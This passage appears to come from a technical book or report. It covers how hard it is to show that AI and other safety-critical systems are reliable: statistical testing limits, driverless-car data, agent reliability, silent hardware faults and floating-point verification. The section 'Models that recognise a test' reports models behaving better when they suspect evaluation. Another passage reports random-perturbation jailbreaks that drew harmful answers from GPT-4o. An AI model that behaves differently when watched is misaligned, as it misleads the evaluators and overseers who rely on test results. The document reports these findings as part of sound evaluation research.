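The figure for cars comes from Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, and uses the 2013 death rate on American roads. Reaching it would show only that driverless cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Showing that they are 20% safer would take about 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence before the cars go on sale. Testing is more practical for the hospital, because with a pharmacist who catches 99 of every 100 harmful misreadings, the model needs only 30,000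 clean orders.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95% confidence" means a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that a system that passed is good enough. Suppose 100 suppliers each submit a system for the 3,000-trial test. Ten of the systems never fail, and 90 fail on average once in 1,000 trials, which is just above the limit. All ten good systems pass, but so do four or five of the bad ones, so about 31% of the systems that pass are bad. The tester's conclusion should therefore depend on what was known about the systems beforehand.

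### The case against demonstrating very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing alone cannot demonstrate the reliability of critical software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start with a flight system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. That corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours, so testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

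Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examine two ways to shorten the wait. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to below 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. If the logarithm of the failure probability kept falling in a straight line, the program would meet the flight target after programmers had removed 23 bugs. But the later bugs would appear so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

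A second approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent versions would have. Testers also can't easily check whether reliable programs fail independently. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a hundred-year test would most likely show no joint failure. Voting among several language models has the same problem, since their developers often train them on similar text.

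Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayes' theorem. They imagine an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability of another t hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the odds of another 1,000 are even, but the chance of a million more is only 0.1%. It would have to run for a billion hours without a failure before the odds of another billion were even.

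Littlewood and Strigini also show why debugging brings diminishing returns. Bugs that cause frequent failures appear early, so the remaining bugs rarely cause failures and removing them improves reliability less. After 40 failures in tests of a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new bug, and ruling that out requires another long test run.

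A good record with earlier products adds less confidence in a new one than one might expect. If a development method has produced n successes in n projects and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the new product still has an 8% chance of missing its target. An observer can be very confident in it only if they had good reasons to be very confident before seeing the record.

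### Evidence from before the test

Engineers know something about a system before they test it. A participant in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that RAND's calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage, although no developer would put one on the road without many precautions. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to account for such knowledge. Ordinary Bayesian methods need a probability for every possible failure rate, which engineers can rarely justify. The conservative version requires only the few beliefs they can defend, and finds the most pessimistic set of probabilities consistent with them.

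Suppose engineers are 90% confident that their cars cause at most ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, a hundredth of the human rate p. The most pessimistic assumption puts the 90% exactly at ε and the other 10% just above p. After n miles without a death, the probability that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers is then

0.9 e^(−εn) / (0.9 e^(−εn) + 0.1 e^(−pn)).

Engineers who start with 90% confidence reach 95% after n = ln(19 × 0.1 / 0.9) / (p − ε), or 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If they start with only 10% confidence, they need 476 million miles.

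After those 69 million miles, the engineers go from 90% confidence in a very ambitious claim to 95% confidence in a weaker one, so most of the assurance comes from what they believed at the start. Under these assumptions, no amount of driving can justify claiming a death rate below ε. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify in the usual ways. It is hard to see what would justify starting with 90% confidence in such a claim about a language model on its own.

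This approach requires much more testing after a failure. To support a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the engineers would need 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion if they had started by treating every failure rate as equally likely. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, add that counting failures without separating them by kind can look cautious but be too optimistic. For example, a monitor that can stop a car may brake for no reason or fail to brake when it should. In one of their scenarios, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor whose analysis separates the two kinds of failure needs about 10 trillion further successes to regain 95% confidence, while one who treats them as the same needs only about a thousandth as many.

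### Faster trials and simulated ones

Testers can also run trials faster than they would occur in real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to show that it meets the flight target. A system that receives one input a day, and can process each in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years. They don't expect flight software to benefit, because it needs so many inputs per hour and already uses its computer's full speed. But the hospital's model could process 3 million orders in days on enough GPUs.

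The slow part would be checking the answers. If a pharmacist needs one minute per order, 3 million orders take 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe a similar shift in conventional software because computers have become cheap. Once testers can simulate enough trials, their confidence depends more on whether the simulator and the program that judges the outputs are right. They also say that the limit varies with the system, the evidence and the money available, and reject the common reading that their 1993 paper fixed it at a figure such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

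Testers can also save trials by looking for failures where they are likely and then correcting for how common those conditions are. Suppose one picture in 100,000 at the level crossing shows a lorry at night in heavy rain, and the network misses the lorry in 2% of such pictures. A tester using random pictures would see this failure about once in 5 million pictures. A tester who collected 1,000 pictures of lorries at night in heavy rain would see it about 20 times, and could multiply 2% by 1/100,000 to get the overall rate of one in 5 million. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It requires an accurate figure for how common each condition is, and it gives no information about conditions that nobody thought of.

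Simulators can generate rare scenes on demand. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million real ones. But if simulated rain affects a camera differently from real rain, every mile simulated in rain has the same error, and simulating more miles doesn't remove it.

### What the driverless fleets have shown

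A large fleet can cover distances that a test programme can't. Another participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* questioned the fleet size in RAND's estimate that 100 cars would need 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. With 100,000 cars each driving one hour a day for 250 days a year, it would take 14 years.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to RAND's requirement of 275 million miles without a death. Federal crash reports for the year to May 2026 list one death, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* on tucson.com. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was then hit by another car whose driver fled. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but a death rate per mile includes deaths regardless of fault, so one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Clubic's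 *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company does not yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

Injuries are common enough to measure. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres for Waymo's cars and an estimated 2.34 for human drivers. At those rates, Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had over 1,000. Chance can't explain a gap that large, so any doubt concerns the comparison, which Waymo calculated itself. Waymo raised the human injury figures by 32% to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police. The comparison excludes motorways, covers cities with almost no snow, and does not fully account for the time of day.

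The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers, separately studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an overall rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. In Austin, however, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

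Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. In the same article, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University warns that totals can hide unusual failures. The president of the IIHS, also quoted there, says that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. These objections concern the size of the advantage and how long it will last, but two separate analyses make it hard to deny that Waymo's cars had an advantage on the streets and in the years studied.

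Waymo began offering driverless rides to the public in October 2020, so most of this evidence came after release. Salako and Muhammad describe a cautious version of that approach, in which a developer starts with a few vehicles and adds more only as the accumulated miles justify it. A company that runs a chatbot can collect trials much faster. At 100 million requests a day, it would have 3 billion in a month, but it would have no equivalent of police reports or insurance claims for identifying wrong answers.

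### Where the assumptions fail for large models

The 3/p rule assumes that trials are independent, that test inputs have the same mix as inputs in real use, that the system does not change, and that somebody can recognise a failure. These assumptions are never exactly true, but large models violate them more than most systems do.

Suppose the hospital's 3 million test orders come from 3,000 note templates, each used 1,000 times with a different patient name. If the template determines whether the model misreads the dose, the hospital has effectively run only 3,000 trials and can claim only one failure in 1,000, not one in a million. Salako and Muhammad calculated what happens when there is doubt about whether trials are independent. Confidence in the system first rises as the clean run grows, but then falls towards zero, because a very long clean run could also mean that the system has been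 operating in unusually easy conditions.

The mix of inputs also changes. According to the National Academies committee, the standard theory of machine learning assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, and its guarantees and algorithms fail when that distribution shifts. If a new drug appears in 1% of notes and the model misreads one in 100 of these, it makes one mistake per 10,000 orders from that drug alone. A test on last year's notes would not have shown this. On a public chatbot, some users deliberately look for prompts that make it fail, so past conversations don't predict the inputs they will send.

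Updates are the third problem. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles engineers need if they replace a car's software after 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers are certain that the new version is at least as safe, they need no more miles. At 99% certainty they need 19 million more, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than the first version needed. The hospital would need over four years to collect 3 million orders at its normal pace. A company that rents out access to a language model may replace the model several times in that period.

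### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a car's brakes, which work the same way on a test track and on the road, a language model can behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and records of conversations and tasks from 61 data sets, some from tests and some from real users, and asked models to rate how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen real case 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

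This study measured models' ability to recognise a test, not how often they do so. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that in about 13% of the conversations in an automated safety audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test. That is a lower limit, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The original results therefore made the model look somewhat better than it was.

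Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well on those, but misbehaves once in 1,000 cases when it doesn't recognise a test. Testers will see about one failure in 10,000 trials and underestimate the real rate by a factor of ten. If the model recognises every test, more trials will not reveal the problem. Testers can make their prompts more realistic or replay real conversations, but they also need to measure how often the model still recognises the test, because the 3/p rule doesn't account for recognition.

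### When the judge is wrong

The tester also needs a test oracle, the software engineers' term for a way to decide whether each answer is correct. If the oracle misses half of all failures, a tester needs 6/p trials without a recorded failure instead of 3/p. An oracle that wrongly rejects one correct order in 1,000 would raise 3,000 false alarms in the hospital's test, and a pharmacist would have to investigate all of them.

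Sometimes nobody can observe the right answer. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a monitor that stops a car. If no crash follows, the monitor may have prevented one or braked for no reason. Engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done without the monitor, and that depends on a model of how other drivers would have reacted, so the list of failures involves some guesswork.

Published tests often contain errors. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller checked ten widely used test sets for machine learning and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and about 6% in the ImageNet validation set. If a model scores 97% on such a test, the answers marked wrong may be the model's mistakes or errors in the labels.

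Tests for programming models use another program as the oracle. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source projects, and a model solves a problem if its repair passes the project's own tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by paying software developers to remove faulty problems. In February 2026 it audited 138 problems that its models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that reject correct repairs. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores. Because these two errors have opposite effects, a score of 80% on this benchmark could be too low or too high.

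### Choosing tests that find failures

Estimating a failure rate requires random sampling, but random sampling is an inefficient way to find faults. Engineers who mainly want to repair the system instead choose inputs that are more likely to break it, so their results are little help in estimating how often it will fail in use.

Testers of conventional software use code coverage to find untested parts of a program. In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed an equivalent for neural networks called neuron coverage, which is the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. If 240 of a network's 300 units do so, coverage is 80%, and the tester looks for inputs that activate the other 60. Pei and colleagues found thousands of incorrect behaviours using a tool that combined this search with a comparison of several networks.

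Later studies separated the two ingredients. In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test pictures with and without the aim of raising neuron coverage. Raising it produced fewer failures, less natural pictures and a narrower range of wrong answers. In 2019, Zenan Li and colleagues had found that coverage on natural pictures was not strongly related to the number of errors. This is probably because activating a unit once shows little about what it does in combination with the others, which is also why branch coverage is uninformative for networks. Coverage can still show that a test set is very uniform, but high coverage is poor evidence of reliability.

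Metamorphic testing can find errors even when the tester doesn't know the correct output. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then compares the two outputs. For example, sin(x) must equal sin(π − x), so a program that gives different results for the two has a bug. For the dose-reading model, changing the patient's name should leave the order unchanged, and writing 500 micrograms instead of 0.5 milligrams should give an equivalent dose. Ordinary code can check thousands of such pairs without a pharmacist reviewing them.

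But a model that always reads 50 mg as 5 mg will pass the name test every time, because it makes the same mistake twice. The tester also has to choose a relation that holds. Age can change the correct dose, so a test that requires the same answer for a child and an adult would flag some correct answers as errors.

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on many random or slightly altered inputs. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who moved from formal verification to fuzzing, reports that it quickly finds real bugs in programs with millions of lines of code. But the number of bugs it finds depends partly on how many the program had and how many earlier tests have removed. If a month of fuzzing finds nothing, the program may be good or the fuzzer may be bad, so the result doesn't guarantee that the program is free of bugs.

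Adversarial search uses each result to choose the next input. With access to the parameters, an engineer can calculate which small change to each pixel will most reduce the score of the correct class, make that change, and repeat until the model's answer changes. With only the outputs, the engineer tries variations and keeps the most promising. These searches find failures that random testing would almost never reach. They can also find pictures or strings of characters that no ordinary user will produce, so the number of failures found is not a failure rate for ordinary use. If a search finds no failures, a better search may still find some.

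Repeating a request with small random changes can expose the gap between a model's average and worst-case behaviour. In 2024 John Hughes and colleagues took harmful requests that language models normally refuse and sent each one up to 10,000 times, with random capitals, scrambled letters within words and a few altered characters. GPT-4o eventually gave a harmful answer to 89% of them. Developers have since added filters around their models, but a small test can still miss rare failures. If one variation in 3,000 works, a tester who tries 100 has a 97% chance of seeing no failure, while an attacker who tries 10,000 has a 96% chance of success.

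### Repeated trials and long tasks

An agent is a program that lets a language model act repeatedly, for example by searching files, editing code or placing orders, until it finishes a task. If each step has a 99% chance of success and the steps are independent, the agent has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without an error. To raise that chance to 99%, it would need to succeed at 99.99% of individual steps. Real steps are rarely independent. An agent may notice an error and correct it, or build the next 50 steps on it, so its chance of finishing the task can be higher or lower than calculated here.

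Developers often report the probability that an agent succeeds on at least one of k attempts. This measure suits mathematics, where a proof checker can pick out the correct attempt. An agent handling refunds gets only one attempt per customer, and a shop with thousands of refunds needs it to succeed on nearly all of them. In 2024, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this purpose called pass^k, which is the probability that all k attempts at the same task succeed.

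In a simulation of customer service, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but it succeeded on all eight of eight attempts for just under a quarter of them. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, it would have succeeded all eight times on only 2% of tasks, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. A shop could therefore give it only the tasks it handles consistently. By 2025 the best models completed more than 80% of these retail tasks on a single attempt. An agent with a uniform 80% chance of success would still succeed eight times in a row on only 17% of tasks.

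In early 2026 Stephan Rabanser and colleagues proposed measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its average success. Their twelve measures cover whether an agent gives consistent results, still works when its instructions and tools change slightly, signals when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious damage when it does fail. They applied the measures to 14 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than average performance.

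METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that agents can handle. It times skilled people on each task, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In December 2025 METR estimated it at 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an uncertainty range of under two hours to more than twenty. The same model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes.

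If the chance of failure per minute were constant, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. The actual figure was shorter, which suggests that this model often failed short tasks for reasons other than their length. Extending the curve to 99% would give a horizon of about seven seconds, which is not a serious estimate because a few faulty tasks would decide the result at that level. Newer models have much longer horizons, but they still fail half the time on tasks at their 50% horizon. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds on more than 99% of tasks of a given kind, a tester would need 300 independent runs with no failures. If each run replaces five hours of skilled work and an expert needs an hour to check it, the checking alone takes 300 hours.

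## Faults in hardware and arithmetic

A test measures a model together with the computer it runs on, but testers usually attribute every failure to the model. Chips sometimes return wrong numbers without warning, and even a working chip rounds most of its results. Either kind of error can change the output of a model whose parameters are all correct.

### What one wrong bit does

Many large models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. If e is the exponent bits read as a whole number and f is the fraction, the value is

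±(1 + f) × 2^(e − 127).

For 0.5, f is 0 and e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the top exponent bit flips, e becomes 254 and the value becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If the lowest fraction bit flips instead, the value becomes 0.5039. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 1.0 into infinity and 1.5 into NaN ("not a number"), a code for undefined results such as 0/0.

Software can easily check for infinities and NaNs, and a value like 1.7 × 10³⁸ often produces one within a few multiplications. An error of 0.8%, like the one in the lowest bit, usually does no more harm than ordinary rounding. Errors between these two sizes are more dangerous because they can change an answer without triggering a check. Engineers call a wrong result that raises no error signal silent data corruption.

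### Where the faults come from

A particle from cosmic radiation can flip a bit once without damaging the chip, so repeating the calculation gives the right result. A manufacturing defect, such as a weak connection, is permanent but may cause errors only at certain temperatures, voltages or input values. Chips also age, so one that passed every test when new can start producing errors months later.

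Permanent defects are now a larger problem in data centres than one-off bit flips, but *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that most earlier studies of neural networks on faulty hardware looked only at one-off flips. Meta (2025) reports about one silent corruption fault per thousand devices, while bit flips from causes such as radiation had fallen to about one per million.

Google's figures are similar. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 of every million chips have defects that manufacturers' tests miss, whereas the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 of every million chips cause silent corruption. That rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 hardware platforms, and newer platforms were not clearly better. Many of the chips that deteriorate in use do so long before the end of their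 expected life.

Defective chips also make mistakes repeatedly. Google added checks to thousands of training jobs and found that AI chips it knew to be defective produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one per chip every 45 days. At Google's average defect rate, a cluster of 16,384 chips would contain about 16 defective ones, which together would produce a wrong output roughly every three days.

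### The Llama 3 training run

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training, or about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, the GPUs' main memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35.

Together, the GPUs and their memory caused 268 interruptions, or one per GPU every nine years. That rate would be respectable for a single machine, but the GPUs work in step, so one failure can stop them all. Meta still used more than 90% of the time for useful training, because software automatically restarted the run from saved copies of the model. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

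Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption, while the rough estimate from Google's figures gives about 19 wrong outputs over the same period. The two numbers measure different things, and screening may have removed some bad chips, but Meta could also count only the cases that somebody noticed.

### What silent errors do to a model

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they failed tests for silent corruption. They paired each one with a healthy server and trained the same model on both, using a compiler that fixes the order of all operations. Two healthy servers would then produce identical results, down to the last bit, so any difference within a pair comes from the faulty hardware.

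The error rate varied enormously between servers. On the worst one, 2.9% of the values output by the attention layers were wrong. On some others, fewer than one in a hundred million were wrong, and three servers made no errors in this test. The training loss looked the same as on a healthy server, even while the parameters were drifting apart. One server matched the healthy server it was paired with for 450 steps before it started to drift.

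In most cases the drift did little harm. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on several question-answering tasks. On one task, the model trained on the healthy server answered 90.8% of the questions correctly, and the models from most of the faulty servers scored within one percentage point of that. Their answers differed from the healthy server's model no more than if the training examples had been in a different order. But on one server the loss jumped near the end of training, and the finished model got every question wrong. On two other servers the loss made a similar jump earlier in training and then recovered.

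Researchers without access to faulty servers simulate the faults. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) modelled part of a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates. They ran 63 small programs with one point in the circuit stuck at 0 or 1, then repeated this for many other points. Of about 600 million corrupted values, 51% had become zero, 48% were ordinary but wrong numbers, and only 1% were infinities or NaNs. When bits flipped, several usually flipped at once, and exponent bits were affected least. The jump from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10³⁸, which comes from flipping a single exponent bit, is therefore untypical, and a check for infinities and NaNs would miss nearly all of these errors.

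The exact percentages may not apply to real chips. Mitra and colleagues call points stuck at 0 or 1 a grossly inaccurate model of real defects. Tung and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that the pattern of errors depends mostly on how the circuit is wired, so other local defects should produce similar patterns.

When a model is in use, there is no training loss to monitor. Meta warns that a faulty chip can give wrong results to thousands of users, and that small deviations take a lot of work to trace.

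### Defences and what they cost

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. A common design adds eight check bits to every 64 data bits, which takes 12.5% more memory. Each check bit records whether the number of ones in a particular group of bits is odd or even. Every bit belongs to a different combination of groups, so the checks that fail identify the flipped bit. This design corrects any single flip and detects any two. It doesn't detect errors in calculation. If a multiplier returns 107 instead of 43, the memory stores 107 without reporting an error.

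Screening aims to find defective chips before they do damage. Manufacturers rarely spend more than a few minutes testing each chip, so data-centre operators run their own tests. Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days during maintenance, and also runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work. On one Google server platform, tests before deployment found 12% of the defective machines. Tests after deployment found 29%, crash logs and other suspicious events 49%, and checks inside applications 10%. Chips can also have built-in circuits that apply stored test patterns during operation. Mitra and colleagues cite figures for one such design, which increases chip area and power use by 1% each and reduces speed by 3%.

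Duplicate execution runs each calculation twice and compares the results, which doubles the computation. Correcting an error by majority vote requires three runs. For training, Ma and colleagues suggest duplicating only some of the work, with a spare machine repeating a different machine's calculations at each step. With one spare for 1,000 machines, this adds 0.1% to the hardware and checks each machine about once every 1,000 steps. It should eventually catch a chip that produces frequent errors, but some of those errors will already have affected the parameters.

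Other methods repeat only the suspicious or sensitive parts of a calculation. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for unusual parameter updates and recompute the latest training step when they find one. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that errors in the queries and keys of attention had especially lasting effects. They recompute the queries and keys and use safeguards that need less computation elsewhere, which adds 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. Both teams injected faults into models of at most about 1.3 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the methods work against real defects in a large training run.

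The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes a detector by Jiao and Yu for models in use. It checks for abnormal patterns while a model generates text and repeats part of the computation when it finds one. In the best case it removed 95.33% of silent corruptions, and it increased running time by 4.12% on average.

### Checksums for matrix products

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, and there is a cheap way to check the result. Take the product

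[[1, 2], [3, 4]] × [[5, 6], [7, 8]] = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

The columns of the result add up to 62 and 72. Engineers can calculate these sums without using the result. Adding up the columns of the first matrix gives (4, 6), and multiplying this row by the second matrix gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72.

Now suppose one bit flips and 43 becomes 107. The first column then adds up to 126 instead of 62, an error of 64. The same method gives expected row sums of 41 and 93, but the second row adds up to 157, also 64 too high. The error must be where that row and column meet, and subtracting 64 from that entry corrects it.

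Multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, and checking the column sums takes about n² more. For n = 4,096 that is an extra 0.02%, although reading the matrices again also takes time. If two errors in the same column cancel out, only the row sums reveal them.

Rounding makes the method much less reliable in practice. With floating-point formats such as bfloat16, the two ways of computing a sum give slightly different answers even when nothing is wrong, so engineers need a threshold above which a difference counts as an error. A threshold of 0.5 misses an error of 0.3, but a much lower one may cause constant false alarms. Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their faulty servers and could not detect the errors reliably.

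Some developers convert the numbers in a model to small whole numbers to save memory and time. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) presents SProbe, a checker for such models. Because sums of whole numbers are exact, SProbe needs no threshold to separate faults from rounding errors. It reports the GPU, position and size of each error, so an operator can see which GPUs are deteriorating. Faults can also occur in SProbe itself, and it doesn't help with models that multiply in floating point.

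### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its next token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer, but in practice the answers often differ, even on healthy hardware.

The order of additions can change the result in floating point. Just above 256, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 2 apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, whereas adding the two 1s together first gives 258. GPUs usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes the differences smaller but doesn't remove them.

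A GPU splits long sums into parts, and its software sets the split according to the size of the job. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The order of additions for one user's prompt can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and every later token depends on that choice.

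In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the same prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then eight named a person's birthplace in different words from the other 992. After they rewrote the GPU routines so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

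This slows the server down. In their speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 60% longer. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, later reported an average slowdown of about 34% for their own version.

A certifier may still find repeatable results worthwhile, because an independent laboratory can rerun a test and expect exactly the same answer, and an accident investigator can replay the request that caused harm. Operators can also find a faulty chip by comparing its output with another chip's, bit by bit. Without repeatability, the hospital's dose-reading model could pass a test on a quiet server and read the same note differently on a busy one. Repeatable answers can still be wrong, and the operator may lose repeatability by changing the type of GPU or updating its software.

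### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

Most neural network verifiers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but rounding can break even simple properties. SoftSign, a nonlinear step in some networks, computes x / (|x| + 1), which never falls as x rises in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can fall in 32-bit arithmetic. The result is 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.9374999 at x = 15.0000029.

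The problem also affected VNN-COMP 2025. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property on the machine that produced them but not on the organisers' machine, a discrepancy they had not noticed in earlier years. They therefore added a second, more tolerant count, which raised SobolBox's wrong verdicts from 55 to 437 and made two other tools, NNV and nnenum, swap places in the ranking. A property that is only just true or false can therefore hold on one machine and fail on another. The organisers suggest looking for counterexamples that work on all hardware.

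An attacker could exploit the gap. In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed how to alter images to fool a classifier that a complete verifier had certified as robust to such changes.

Engineers can often protect a proof against rounding error by leaving a margin. The output of the earlier two-unit network never exceeds 2, so the limit of 2.5 holds even if rounding adds 0.1. But this requires a guaranteed bound on the total rounding error, and such bounds tend to become too loose in deep networks. A margin also doesn't help against a defective chip, whose errors can be almost any size.

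Another approach is to verify the program that actually runs, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight established verifiers for C programs on 912 cases with known answers, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per case. On average, the tools solved 42% of the cases about single layers, but fewer than 10% in every category of whole networks.

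Results varied widely between tools. CBMC gave correct verdicts on 257 of the 711 whole-network cases, but also raised 48 false alarms. ESBMC made no mistakes but solved only 38. PeSCo reported ten false properties as proved, which is a more serious error than a false alarm. Versions of ESBMC from 2022 and 2023 gave many wrong verdicts on these cases because of a bug that its developers discovered only when the first version of this benchmark came out.

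Engineers must choose between tools that handle millions of parameters but ignore rounding and tools that model rounding exactly but struggle with a few hundred units. The standard file format for networks, ONNX, doesn't fix the order of additions, which affects rounding, so a proof that models rounding exactly has to specify a particular implementation as well as a network.

### Are some problems beyond digital computers?

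Holger Boche, Adalbert Fono and Gitta Kutyniok argue that digital hardware has a more basic limitation. A standard way to reconstruct an image from incomplete measurements, as in a medical scanner, is to pick the simplest image that fits them. In a paper first released in 2022, the three researchers proved that for some versions of this method, no digital algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the correct solution for every possible input.

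A small problem shows how this can happen. Find the x₁ and x₂ that minimise

|x₁| + |x₂|, subject to ax₁ + bx₂ = 1,

where a and b are close to 1. If a is larger, the solution is (1/a, 0), and if b is larger, it is (0, 1/b). An algorithm reads a and b digit by digit and has to answer after finitely many digits. If every digit so far is consistent with a = b = 1, later digits could still make either number larger, so the right answer could be close to (1, 0) or to (0, 1). These points are 1.41 apart, and any answer is at least about 0.7 away from one of them. A faster computer or more memory doesn't help.

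The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on most models in use. A real scanner supplies numbers with a fixed number of digits, and a computer can solve the problem for those numbers. The answer may be wrong for the patient because the true values of a and b differ slightly from the scanner's, but measurement noise causes the same uncertainty and is usually much larger than rounding. Boche and his co-authors suggest that analog hardware could avoid the limit for some of these problems, but their proof assumes a machine that handles real numbers exactly, which no physical device does.

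The result has even less bearing on language models, because a prompt is a finite list of tokens that the computer receives exactly, with no endless digits to read. The theorem matters more for claims that reconstruction software is accurate for every possible measurement. An engineer certifying such software would need to restrict the claim to measurements where a small change doesn't make the solution jump.

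## Limiting the harm an unproven model can do in operation

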